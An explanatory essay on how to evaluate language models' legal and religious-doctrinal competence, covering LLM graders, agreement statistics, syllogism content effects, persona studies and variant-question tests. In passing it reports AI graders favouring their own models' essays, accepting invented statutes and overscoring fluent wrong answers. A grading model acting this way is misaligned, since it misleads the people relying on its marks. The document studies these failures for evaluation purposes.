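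Namazov and colleagues report that their expert work on ten cases cost thousands of euros. An evaluator who can't afford two experts for every answer can still have a second one mark a random sample. The Japanese study had seven experts and 189 essays. If each expert had also marked a few essays in a neighbouring subject, the researchers might have learned whether civil law really was the models' worst subject or just had the strictest grader.

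## Using a model as the grader

*GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger et al., 2026) gave 32 models 81 practice cases from a German state-examination course in public law. For each case, a model had to write a full legal opinion with the usual steps of issue, rule, application and conclusion. This produced 2,592 essays, nearly fourteen times as many as in the Japanese study. Three language models marked all the essays for about $32, or less than half a cent per mark.

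### What the grader sees and returns

An automated grader works from a fixed instruction, into which a program pastes the material for each answer. GPBam's graders work as follows:

1. The grader receives the role of an examiner at a German law faculty, along with the case, a reference solution and the model's essay.
2. It divides the reference solution into sections and finds the matching parts of the essay.
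3. It compares the conclusions, the application of the rules to the facts, and the citations.
4. It returns an explanation, some feedback and a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
5. A program reads the scores and takes the median of the three graders.

Experts should then mark some of the same answers without seeing the automated scores, so the evaluator can compare the two sets of scores answer by answer. Nobody has yet done this for GPBam. The researchers did test the graders on answers whose proper score was obvious. The reference solutions scored 100 out of 100 on every case, while a solution to a different case and a copy of the facts both scored 0. So the graders don't pass an essay just because it reads like expert legal prose. A harder test would be to replace one decisive statute in a reference solution with an irrelevant one and see whether the score falls.

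The instruction lets graders credit an essay that differs from the reference solution if they are certain the difference is legally sound. Judging that takes legal knowledge, and when the three graders took the exam, they scored 30, 31 and 44. The instruction also allows full marks only for essays that reach the same result as the reference solution. If a Hanafi jurist had written the solution for the estate left to a grandfather and a brother, a grader following such an instruction would take marks off a perfect Shafi'i answer.

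The models' scores ranged from 5 to 76. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash were far ahead, and no other model scored above 44. When seven of the models were given the text of the statutes that the reference solutions cite, their scores rose by only 2 to 6 points, which suggests that using the law was harder for them than finding it. Models that wrote longer essays tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Their essays may have been more complete, but graders were instructed to mark a short essay without detailed application well below a long one that attempts it, so they may have given some credit for length.

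### Fluent answers with the wrong law

A grader and the model it marks have often learned from much of the same text, and their developers have trained both to write clear, balanced prose. They may therefore make the same mistakes and favor the same style. Suppose a model has to say whether, under Shafi'i law, a man's sale of his uncle's car without permission is valid. It says in three tidy paragraphs that the sale is suspended until the uncle consents, and it mentions that other jurists disagree. That is the Hanafi and Maliki rule, whereas Shafi'i jurists hold the sale void from the start. A grader that has also mixed up the schools will miss the error, and may even give the answer credit for mentioning the disagreement.

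One experiment shows how large the error can be. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three models in the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model had to draft a judgment. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the drafts. GPT-4o had a rubric with eight criteria and a correct analysis of the case in twelve points.

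| Model | Legal provisions (of 30), committee | Legal provisions, GPT-4o | Language (of 10), committee | Language, GPT-4o | Total (of 100), committee | Total, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 85 |

A candidate needs 50 points to pass. The committee failed all three drafts, but all three would have passed comfortably on GPT-4o's marks. The two sets of marks were fairly close for language, except for Bielik, a small Polish model, and almost as far apart as possible for law.

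GPT-4o sometimes noticed a mistake but gave it too little weight. In the exam case, a public buyer had rejected a company's bid over an incomplete document. Under the correct analysis, Article 107(2) of the procurement law required the buyer to ask the company for what was missing. Bielik relied instead on Article 107(3), which restricts such additions. GPT-4o called this a "minor discrepancy" and took off two points, although the outcome depended on it. It also described the provisions Claude cited as correctly referenced, but the committee found that some of them did not exist.

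The study used only three drafts on one case and a grader that is now old, so its results can't establish how often this happens. The committee also knew that models had written the drafts, which may have made it harsher, and its score of zero for all three on legal provisions does look severe. GPT-4o's instructions omitted the rule that a fundamental error disqualifies a candidate. These differences could explain some of the 63-point average gap in the totals, but the grader was still wrong to accept an article that doesn't exist. FMG-BENCH's graders were lenient too, at least compared with its simulated clergy.

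### Marking each issue separately

GPT-4o was given the correct analysis and still gave Bielik 28 out of 30, so supplying the right answer is not enough. Lee and colleagues leave the grader less room for a general impression by using LEGIT, their set of issue trees from Korean judgments. For each issue, the grader decides, as their lawyers did, whether the model's answer raised it and whether the answer reached the court's conclusion.

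In one case, an insurer refused to pay after a man died, and the beneficiaries of his policy sued. The main issue was whether his death was an insured accident. It had three sub-issues, because the accident had to be sudden, fortuitous and external. The court dismissed the claim. OpenAI's o3 went wrong on the last condition by deciding from a paramedic's report that the man had choked. A smaller model, EXAONE 3.5, never listed the three conditions. A single low mark would not have distinguished these mistakes.

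Lee and colleagues combine the decisions into a score out of 10, where N is the number of issues below the claim itself:

score = 5 (if the final order is correct) + 2 × (issues raised / N) + 3 × (issues correct / N)

Suppose an answer to the insurance case correctly dismisses the claim, raises two of the four issues, and gets both right. It scores 5 + 2 × 2/4 + 3 × 2/4 = 7.5. An answer that said only "claim dismissed" would score 5, not far below the 5.71 average of GPT-4.1, the best of 12 models. An evaluator interested in reasoning should therefore report the last two parts of the score separately.

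Two groups of lawyers and ten model graders scored answers in this way. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was as follows:

| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Lawyers with lawyers | 0.87 |
| Lawyers with GPT and Gemini graders | 0.62 to 0.74 |
| Lawyers with Gemma 3 12B | 0.53 |
| Lawyers with Gemma 3 4B | 0.20 |

Half of the score depends on the final order, which is fairly easy to check, so agreement on the reasoning alone may well be lower. When Lee and colleagues compared a Gemini grader with the lawyers issue by issue, the grader rarely refused credit that the lawyers would have given. It mostly erred by giving credit for legal concepts that resembled the right one but were different, as a grader might accept "suspended" for "void" in the case of the uncle's car.

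The researchers also tried a coarser method, in which model graders read the whole judgment and gave it one score from 0 to 10, with 0, 3, 7 and 10 defined. The graders agreed with one another less than when they marked issue by issue. No lawyers used the coarse scale, so the comparison shows that marking issue by issue makes model graders more consistent, but not whether it makes them more accurate. Zubaer and colleagues cite better evidence on accuracy from another legal test, in which scores based on separate criteria from the reference answer correlated with experts' judgments at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a single overall score.

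Grading each issue separately takes more computing time, and someone has to identify the issues. Lee and colleagues had Gemini extract them from the judgments, then inspected and corrected the 300 test cases by hand. An evaluator working on Shafi'i sales law has no court judgment to start from, so a jurist would need to list the issues.

### Marking up the reference solution

It takes less work to mark the important passages in an answer that already exists. *GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 310 questions in the Greek bar exams. In one, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient with acid from a mislabelled bottle. The reference answer holds the assistant liable for her own negligence under Article 914 of the Civil Code, and the dermatologist liable as her employer under Article 922. Lawyers marked the words essential to a correct answer and highlighted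 the passages on facts, cited articles and analysis in different colours. The grader scores each of the three from 1 to 10.

Two lawyers also marked model answers to 87 questions. To compare the graders with them, Chlapanis and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of tested models, they calculated from the lawyers' marks how likely a gap at least as large would be by chance, and did the same with the grader's marks:

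soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of (1 − |p from lawyers − p from grader|)

If p is 0.02 for the lawyers and 0.42 for the grader, both favour the same model, but the grader's confidence is much lower, so the pair counts for only 0.60.

| Grader | Without marked passages | With marked passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.751 | 0.794 |
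| Gemma 3 27B | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.542 | 0.372 |

The two lawyers' agreement with each other was 0.85. GPT-4.1 and its mini version matched that only when given the marked passages. The match is approximate because the researchers compared the lawyers with each other, but each grader with both lawyers combined. Marking the passages made two of the seven graders worse, including Gemma 3 27B, which had been the best grader without the marks. An evaluator should therefore test the chosen grader with and without marked passages before paying lawyers to highlight every answer.

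The smaller GPT grader did as well as the larger one and costs less. Lee and colleagues found that smaller versions of strong models could agree with lawyers more than the larger versions did, because they graded more strictly. Checking a grader against experts is therefore much more reliable than judging it by its size or general ability.

Letting the grader rely on its own knowledge would save the expense of a reference solution, but it is hard to recommend for a specialised tradition. Without a reference solution, GPBam's graders would be judging essays from an exam on which none of them scored even half marks. However, a reference solution can be wrong, as the key for *salam* was, and where schools disagree the evaluator has to pay for one solution per school.

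### One grader or three

A panel costs little more than a single grader, as GPBam's $32 bill shows. It can also be more accurate. In a comparison of 27 models with examiners' marks on German exam scripts, cited by Zubaer and colleagues, pooling three models raised agreement with the examiners (weighted kappa) by up to 0.15 over the best of the three. Choosing models from different developers also limits favouritism. GPBam's graders gave their own essays an estimated 1.6 to 2.7 points too many. Correcting for this and for a smaller bias towards models from the same developer cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's lead over Qwen3.5 397B from 2.3 points to 0.2.

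The median removes the effect of one unusually harsh or generous grader, but it can't correct a mistake that at least two of the three make. To look for shared mistakes, Zubaer and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, mark 21 of the essays. It ranked them in much the same order as the panel, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but its marks rose by only about 5.6 points for every 10-point rise in the panel's. The two agreed on the weak essays, but Opus 5 gave the stronger ones lower marks. Judging by its comments, the panel was too forgiving of invented provisions and reversed conclusions. Opus 5 may simply be strict, and there are no human marks to check this against, but GPT-4o was forgiving in the same way in Poland.

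### Good averages, unreliable marks

GPBam's three graders ranked the 32 models almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, but they agreed less on single essays, where the correlations were 0.78 to 0.81. The gap between agreement on model rankings and agreement on single essays was larger when LegalScope compared its grader with lawyers.

Random errors cancel out in averages, and a short calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose, for simplicity, that each model's answers are all equally good. Let V be the variance in quality between models, and E the variance of a grader's random error on one answer. If two graders make independent errors, their marks correlate as follows:

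- on single answers: V / (V + E)
- on averages of n answers: V / (V + E/n)

With V = 1 and E = 3, the correlation on single answers is 0.25. When marks are averaged over 81 answers, it rises to 1 / (1 + 3/81), or about 0.96. These graders could rank models well, but three quarters of the variation in their single marks would be noise. A student would learn very little from either grader about whether one answer on inheritance was right.

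Averaging doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction. If a grader never detects when an answer follows the wrong school, a model that often confuses the schools will keep its undeserved points no matter how many answers are marked. Soft pairwise accuracy can't show whether individual marks are reliable, because it compares models, not answers.

Correlation also ignores how generous a grader is. In the Polish exam, the committee's three totals correlate with GPT-4o's at 0.80. Three pairs are far too few to prove anything, but they illustrate how a grader can correlate well with experts and still pass every candidate who should have failed. In GPBam, the Qwen and DeepSeek graders ranked the models almost identically, yet Qwen gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 90 and DeepSeek gave it 74. An evaluator should therefore report weighted kappa on single answers and the average difference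 from the experts' marks, alongside the experts' kappa with one another.

Comparing automated scores with people's exam results is risky for the same reason. Chlapanis and colleagues report that the best models beat the average Greek candidate by 8.4 to 7.8, but an automated grader marked the models and the official committee marked the candidates. When lawyers marked five models on the 2024 exam, all five scored below the average candidate. The best model in the automated ranking was not among those five, so it may have been better than the average candidate, but we can't tell from its 8.4 alone.

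### What experts still have to check

A reasonable test of Shafi'i sales law would give three grader models from different developers a Shafi'i reference solution and separate criteria for the rule, its application and the authorities cited. Before relying on the scores, the evaluator should have two Shafi'i experts mark a sample of the answers. If the graders agree with the experts much less than the experts agree with each other, the scores are not ready to use, even for ranking models, unless the evaluator can show that the errors are random.

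Whatever the sample shows, an expert should judge any answer that splits the panel widely, cites an authority missing from the reference solution, or argues for a different conclusion. The graders are least equipped to judge these answers, which may be made up or may be better than the reference solution. An expert should also check any single mark that someone will act on, such as a student's grade or the approval of a ruling for publication.

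The rest of the experts' time is best spent checking a random sample of high-scoring answers, because the graders in the Polish, Korean and German studies all seem to have scored too high. If 5% of the high-scoring answers rest on an invented or irrelevant authority, the chance that a sample of n answers includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 64% for 20 answers and 95% for 59.

Lee and colleagues paid their lawyers about $187 an hour for a total of just under 13 hours, and two groups each marked 44 answers in that time. Each group's marking cost about $27 per answer, so having one group mark 59 answers would cost about $1,600. Complete German legal opinions would take much longer to read. The evaluator would have to repeat the check after changing the grader or its instruction, since the same marked passages that helped GPT-4.1-mini made Gemma worse.

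## Telling competence from conformity

Accurate grading shows whether a model's answers are right, but not how the model arrived at them. Suppose a model matches the answer key on 36 of 40 questions about Shafi'i sales law. It may have applied the school's rules, repeated rulings from its training data, or given the answer that most Muslim jurists give, which is often the Shafi'i answer too. If the graders are believers, a devout tone may also have raised its score slightly.

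Competence is the ability to reach and justify conclusions by the tradition's methods, including in new cases and for positions the model would not choose. Conformity means adopting the answer or tone that the tradition's authorities or the graders approve of. Both lead to the same answer on ordinary questions, so an evaluator needs questions on which their answers would differ.

### Six ways to change a question

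Most of these examples build on the case of the man who sold his uncle's car without asking. The uncle agreed to the sale the next day, but under Shafi'i law it was void from the start.

| Test | Changed question | Competent answer | Conforming answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name another school | Is the sale valid under Hanafi law? | Yes, because the uncle consented. | No, as in Shafi'i law. |
| Alter one relevant fact | Under Shafi'i law, what if the uncle had asked his nephew to sell the car? | The sale is valid, because the nephew was his proxy. | It is void, because the nephew did not own the car. |
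| Stipulate a new rule | An invented school lets an owner approve such a sale within three days. What if the uncle agrees on the second day, or on the fifth? | The sale is valid in the first case and void in the second. | The answer is the same for both days, and comes from a real school. |
| Plant a false premise | Since Shafi'i law suspends the sale until the uncle consents, who pays for repairs in the meantime? | Shafi'i law does not suspend the sale. It was never valid. | The buyer pays. |
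| Ask for the minority position | How could someone defend Ibn Abbas's refusal to scale down inheritance shares? | God would not assign more than the whole estate, so some heirs must bear the shortfall. | Ibn Abbas was wrong, because the companions agreed to scale the shares. |
| Ask for an objection that insiders would accept | What is the best objection to the rule that a seller must own the goods? | The school allows *salam*, in which the seller may not have the goods yet. | The rule is bad for trade. |

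Each test needs a control, because a model can learn to react to any change, relevant or not. A model that reverses its verdict whenever a fact changes would pass the proxy question, so the evaluator should also change an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the car. Other control questions should name a second school that agrees with the first, or contain a premise that looks suspicious but is true.

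False premises about doctrine are more informative than those in IslamicLegalBench, which are mostly bibliographic. To handle the repairs question, the model only has to know the rule and notice that the question contradicts it.

Defending the minority position is hard for a model that has learned only which view prevailed. LegalScope's paired stances test this for court cases, and Rav's attempt to prove a dead mouse pure is a much older example. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reports that models could argue for opposing views as debaters, but as judges they took definite positions on questions without a consensus, often using utilitarian reasoning in moral dilemmas. To find out whether a model can defend Ibn Abbas's view, an evaluator therefore has to ask for that defence, since asking "Who was right, Ibn Abbas or Umar?" is a way to learn about the model's leanings.

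An objection from outside is much easier to write than one insiders would accept. Anyone can complain that the ownership rule costs traders money, but a Shafi'i jurist could agree and still apply it. An objection based on *salam* is harder for him to dismiss because he accepts *salam* himself. He would probably reply that *salam* concerns goods known only by description, which the seller can obtain anywhere, while the man in the hadith was selling particular goods that he might fail to get. To give both the objection and the reply, a model needs some understanding of why the rule has the limits it does. The Twelver jurists who used analogy against Sunni inheritance law were also arguing from something their opponents accepted.

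### When the prompt changes the world

Testing a model on an invented rule is the best way to keep it from relying on recall, because no text contains the answer. LegalScope does this with questions about the fictional State of Columbia.

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models prompts about a fictional river village where two men forecast the water level each week. One is right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. Each man then endorses explanations of local events. For example, he might blame a summer fever on goat pens or on the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster extra credit when he named a natural cause, but almost none when he named a spirit.

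Guan then told the models that they were lifelong residents of a village where everyone believes in spirits. The models found claims about spirits more credible, but in four of those five models the better forecaster still gained much less from his record when he named a spirit.

Guan takes this as a sign that models separate natural from spiritual knowledge even when the prompt assumes that spirits exist. It is only weak evidence that they ignore stipulated rules, because a villager who believes in spirits could reasonably doubt that a man who forecasts the river well knows anything about spirits. A stronger test would add the missing rule to the prompt, perhaps that the villagers regard accurate forecasts as a sign of the spirits' favour. If a model still gave the better forecaster no extra credit, it would be failing to reason from the villagers' point of view.

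### Measuring the pull of a believable conclusion

When people judge whether a conclusion follows from some premises, they tend to accept conclusions they already believe. Psychologists have long studied this content effect, a simple form of the problem, and language models show it too.

The organisers of SemEval, a yearly series of competitions for language software, devoted Task 11 of the 2026 edition to it. One of their examples, in simpler words, is:

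- Not all canines are fish.
- No fish are mammals.
- Therefore, every canine is a mammal.

A model that answers "valid" when an argument's conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises has probably judged the conclusion instead of the argument. A model that marks a Shafi'i ruling as correct because it seems fair makes the same kind of mistake.

The dataset contains 960 of these three-line arguments, called syllogisms. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, give the breakdown:

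| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 240 | 240 |
| Invalid | 234 | 246 |

The competition score divides accuracy by a penalty that grows with the content effect, CE:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and both accuracy and the content effect (CE) are in percentage points. A model with 90% accuracy and no content effect scores 90. With an effect of 5, it scores 90 / (1 + ln 6) = 90 / 2.79, or about 32. The score falls fastest when the effect is small. An effect of 1 lowers it from 90 to 53, while going from 5 to 20 lowers it only from 32 to 22.

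The organisers calculate the content effect (CE) by averaging four gaps in accuracy. Two compare believable with unbelievable arguments, one among valid arguments and the other among invalid ones. The remaining two compare valid with invalid arguments, and these also pick up a model's general preference for one answer. A model that answers "invalid" too often, whatever the argument is about, will show a large content effect by this measure.

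In one of Akinfaderin and Diallo's tests, a language model translated each argument into logical notation, and a program called a solver checked whether the conclusion followed. The translations contained mistakes, which usually made valid arguments look invalid. The system correctly judged 50.5% of the believable valid arguments and 53.9% of the unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, it was right on 98.0% of the believable ones and 97.2% of the unbelievable ones. Believability made very little difference, but the reported content effect was 26.28.

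Chance also strongly affects the score. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, simulated systems that were equally accurate on all four kinds of argument and so had no content effect. The English test set has only 191 arguments, about 48 of each kind, so random errors rarely fall evenly across the four kinds. They calculated that an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would show a measured effect of about 2.3 on average, which cuts its score to less than half that of a perfect system. By the same formula, a single wrong answer would lower a perfect score from 100 to about 58. Only four of the submissions they plotted for this test had a content effect that chance could not easily explain.

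Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, use a better measure for this purpose:

content effect = ½ × [(valid believable − valid unbelievable) + (invalid unbelievable − invalid believable)]

Each term is the model's accuracy on that kind of argument. Random errors can push the result up or down, so they tend to cancel out, and a general preference for "invalid" does not affect the result. For the solver, the result is ½ × [(50.5 − 53.9) + (97.2 − 98.0)], or about −2 points.

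### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested ten models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B, as percentages of correct judgments:

| Kind of argument | Answering at once | Reasoning in writing first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5 | 86.6 |
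| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Content effect (points) | 34.8 | 9.6 |

The researchers then looked for a cause in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For each model, they took the average activations for arguments it called valid and subtracted the average activations for arguments it called invalid. The difference is a direction in activation space that represents validity for that model. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using single statements that the model called true or false.

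Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the two models the researchers examined most closely, the directions for validity and plausibility had a similarity between 0.48 and 0.64. Validity had a similarity of at most 0.13 with two unrelated distinctions, including the one between harmful and harmless requests.

Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations could also change its verdict on whether an argument was valid. So the overlap can affect the model's answers. Models with more overlap tended to have larger content effects. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises, but they did not test this.

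Written reasoning reduced the content effect but not the overlap. An evaluator should therefore let a model reason before it answers if it will also do so for users, and should not assume that good results will carry over to answers given without reasoning.

The same method would work for doctrine. An evaluator could write sound and unsound arguments in Shafi'i law, half with conclusions that most modern readers would find fair and half with conclusions they would not. A sound argument that a murderer may not inherit from his victim would go in the first half, and a sound argument that a son takes twice a daughter's share would go in the second. A model with a content effect would tend to reject the second argument and accept an unsound one for equal shares. The evaluator would have to check what her readers find fair, because a devout reader might have the opposite reaction.

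### Why syllogisms are only a partial guide

Syllogisms come in 256 forms, and in traditional logic 24 of them are valid. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form, then had a program look up the form in a table. This system scored a perfect 100 on the English test. When Gemini judged the arguments itself, it was right 98.4% of the time but scored only 45.7. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also got a perfect score by looking up the 24 valid forms.

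No such table exists for Hanafi law or Catholic doctrine. The competition's basic task gives all the relevant premises in the question, but a jurist has to find the premises, decide which authority ranks higher and judge whether two cases are alike. A valid syllogism also stays valid whatever premises are added, while a judge who has awarded a husband a share of his wife's estate has to withdraw it on learning that he killed her. A model could therefore show no content effect on syllogisms and still be unable to do any of this.

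Even syllogisms depend partly on the tradition. Take this argument from the dataset, again in simpler words:

- All roses are flowers.
- No flowers are trees.
- Therefore, some trees are not roses.

A question about validity has to name the logic, because the answer can depend on it. Here the conclusion follows in Aristotle's logic, which assumes that terms like "tree" apply to something. It does not follow in modern logic, because the premises leave open whether there are any trees. The answer key uses Aristotle's logic. Akinfaderin and Diallo's solver found the argument invalid, and they blame the wording of the original. But they had given the solver only the assumption that roses and flowers exist, not that trees do, so it would have rejected the argument even after a perfect translation. Kartáč and colleagues traced six of their system's ten errors on the test set to differences between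 the two logics and the other four to clear mistakes.

### Can adherents spot the imitator?

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed another way to tell whether someone understands a position they reject. In his ideological Turing test, a person tries to argue like a member of the other side, and real members try to spot the imitator. The game that Evans and colleagues played with Christians and non-Christians has the same basic design.

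Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a large version of this test with 902 American writers. Each wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, and about half were lying. Another 746 people then tried to pick out the fakes. They did no better than chance, even with statements supposedly from their own party. A text-analysis program was right about 70% of the time, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that readers missed. When the researchers tried GPT-4 as a judge in 2024, it mistook even more of the fakes for real statements than people did.

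This may show that the two parties understand each other well, or that 100 words on a familiar topic are easy to fake, since most Americans know which party wants to restrict abortion. The writers also didn't have to answer any questions.

Models do well in similar tests. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time and decide which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans*, models did much worse without such instructions. The instructions presumably did not make GPT-4.5 any better at reasoning, so the difference must come largely from its manner.

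*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish version in which judges finished 36 games with 17 correct identifications, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided. The researchers point out that such a result could come from either a skilful imitator or a weak judge.

404 Media reports an experiment in which people judged a model's impersonations of British public figures to be more authentic than the figures' real answers. Herbold, one of the researchers, noted that the comparison was a little unfair because the politicians had been speaking off the cuff on television.

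Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, found something similar with philosophical views. They had a model impersonate more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science and rate 30 statements that the real people had already rated, such as "Electrons exist." On average, the model's ratings were within a few percent of theirs, but the views it expressed were more coherent. This added coherence would count against the model if it were judged as an imitator, though coherence is normally a virtue in a philosopher.

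Results like these are weak evidence of whether a model can reason from the views it imitates. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this more directly in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 personas, including Charles Darwin. The trained models identified themselves as the character 98% of the time. The researchers then had each model state a claim the character would have believed but that is now known to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. When a later question depended on that claim, the models reasoned from it only 34.5% of the time. When a user objected that many experts disagreed, the models stood by the claim 14% of the time.

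More thorough training, which included a written account of the character's outlook, raised these figures to 70% and 62%. So the gap between voice and reasoning depends on how developers build a persona. A model that drops the aether may also be trying not to mislead the user. An evaluator can better test detached reasoning by asking what Darwin would have inferred, because the model can then answer correctly without asserting anything false.

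Guan found a similar gap with religious belief. The models were given real people's survey answers and asked to respond as those people would. They matched the believers' starting confidence fairly well (5.1 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, against 5.4 for the people). After a trusted expert who shared the belief said that how it worked was "a mystery", the people's confidence fell by 0.6 points, while the models' barely moved (−0.25 to +0.09). The models had apparently learned that mystery is acceptable in religion and applied the idea more strictly than believers do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) notes that most earlier research compared models with people on fixed opinions, which would not have revealed this.

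An ideological Turing test would be more useful if the judges were experts in the tradition and could put new cases to both players, change a fact halfway through, or ask what would make a player give up a position. To test competence, the judges should also record and report separately whether the player seemed genuine and whether the argument was good, because a learned outsider might argue perfectly and still sound like an outsider. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, used both criteria in a game in which students argued for their own side or the opposite one, but a player had to succeed on both to win.

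### Two models and forty cases

In this invented example, an evaluator combines the variant tests by writing 40 cases in Hanafi law and asking each in four forms: the standard question, the same question under Shafi'i law, the Hanafi question with one relevant fact changed, and the Hanafi question with a false premise. The two schools agree on 20 of the cases and differ on the other 20. Since a model's answers can vary, she runs the test five times, which gives her 200 sets of four answers, one to each form.

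| Form of the question | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 80% |
| Other school | 45% | 76% |
| Changed fact | 60% | 78% |
| False premise | 50% | 74% |
| All four forms | 25% (50 of 200 sets) | 64% (128 of 200 sets) |

She has to count the last row set by set, because the other rows don't determine it. Model B failed 20%, 24%, 22% and 26% of the questions in the four forms. It would have got 74% of the sets completely right if those failures had overlapped as much as possible, but only 8% if no two had fallen in the same set.

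On the standard questions alone, Model A looks better. But at most half of its correct answers there can have survived the change of school, since 45 is half of 90. The evaluator can learn more by splitting the results for the other school:

| Answers under Shafi'i law | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| The schools agree | 82 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| The schools differ | 8 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

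A model that ignored the words "Shafi'i law" and repeated its Hanafi answers would get about 90% right where the schools agree and 0% where they differ, for a total of 45%. Model A's scores are close to these. The evaluator might have concluded from the total alone that Model A knew roughly half of Shafi'i law.

Model A may never have learned the Shafi'i rules, which would be ignorance rather than conformity. To find out, she can put the relevant rule in the prompt and ask again. If Model A then answers most of the disputed cases correctly, it was missing information. If it keeps giving the Hanafi answer, it is not using the rule it was given. Either way, ignorance of Shafi'i law can't be the whole explanation, because Model A also did badly when she changed a fact or planted a false premise in questions about Hanafi law.

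When she checks whether chance could explain a difference, she should treat the sample size as 40, because repeating a question five times does not make it five different cases. The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is about 8 points for a gap like the one on the standard questions, so Model A's lead of 10 points could easily be luck. Model B's lead of 39 points in the last row is nearly four times its standard error of about 10, so it is very unlikely to be luck.

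She can reasonably conclude that Model B is safer for unfamiliar cases and that Model A's 90% overstates what it can do. Someone who only wants to look up standard Hanafi rulings might still choose Model A. She cannot conclude that Model B reasons well in the remaining 64% of sets, because it could have reached some correct verdicts for bad reasons. To check, an expert would have to read a sample of its explanations. She should also keep the cases private, since a model trained on the variants can recall those answers too.

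### If the tradition itself asks for piety

A believer might object that these tests omit part of what her tradition means by competence. According to the Talmud, the law follows Hillel's school because its members were gentle and modest, not because they were cleverer. Many Muslims would not accept a ruling from someone who does not pray, however well he argued for it.

Part of this objection is about fidelity to sources, which the tests already cover. If a school requires its jurists to follow its established opinions, even a clever departure from them is an error by the school's own rules, and the answer key should record it as one.

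Piety often determines whose ruling people may follow, not whether the reasoning behind it is correct. In *al-Mustasfa*, his work on legal theory, al-Ghazali treated good character as a condition for relying on a jurist's opinion, but not for the soundness of the jurist's own reasoning. On this view, a model could reason correctly in Islamic law and still have no authority to issue a fatwa. The Indonesian scholars who forbid chatbots from issuing fatwas can accept a high test score without changing their position.

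Some believers would go further and say that only a devout person can see what a text requires. If they are right, devout people should answer new cases better, and experts in the tradition would notice the difference. A model that answered such cases as well as devout jurists would be evidence against the claim. A difference that never appeared in any answer or argument might still matter a great deal to believers, but a grader could not assess it.

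The objection does limit one of the tests. A Muslim jurist may refuse to reason from an invented rule that contradicts the Qur'an, and her refusal would not show incompetence. An evaluator can avoid this problem by inventing rules about minor matters, such as the number of days an owner has to approve a sale, or by attributing the rule to a fictional school.

Some traditions also have conventions for how a ruling should sound. Muftis, the jurists who issue fatwas, often end with the words "God knows best". An evaluator can give a separate mark for following these conventions. To check that they don't affect the mark for correctness, she can remove the pious phrases from a correct answer, add them to an incorrect one, and have both graded again. If either mark for correctness changes, the graders are rewarding pious phrasing as if it were correctness.
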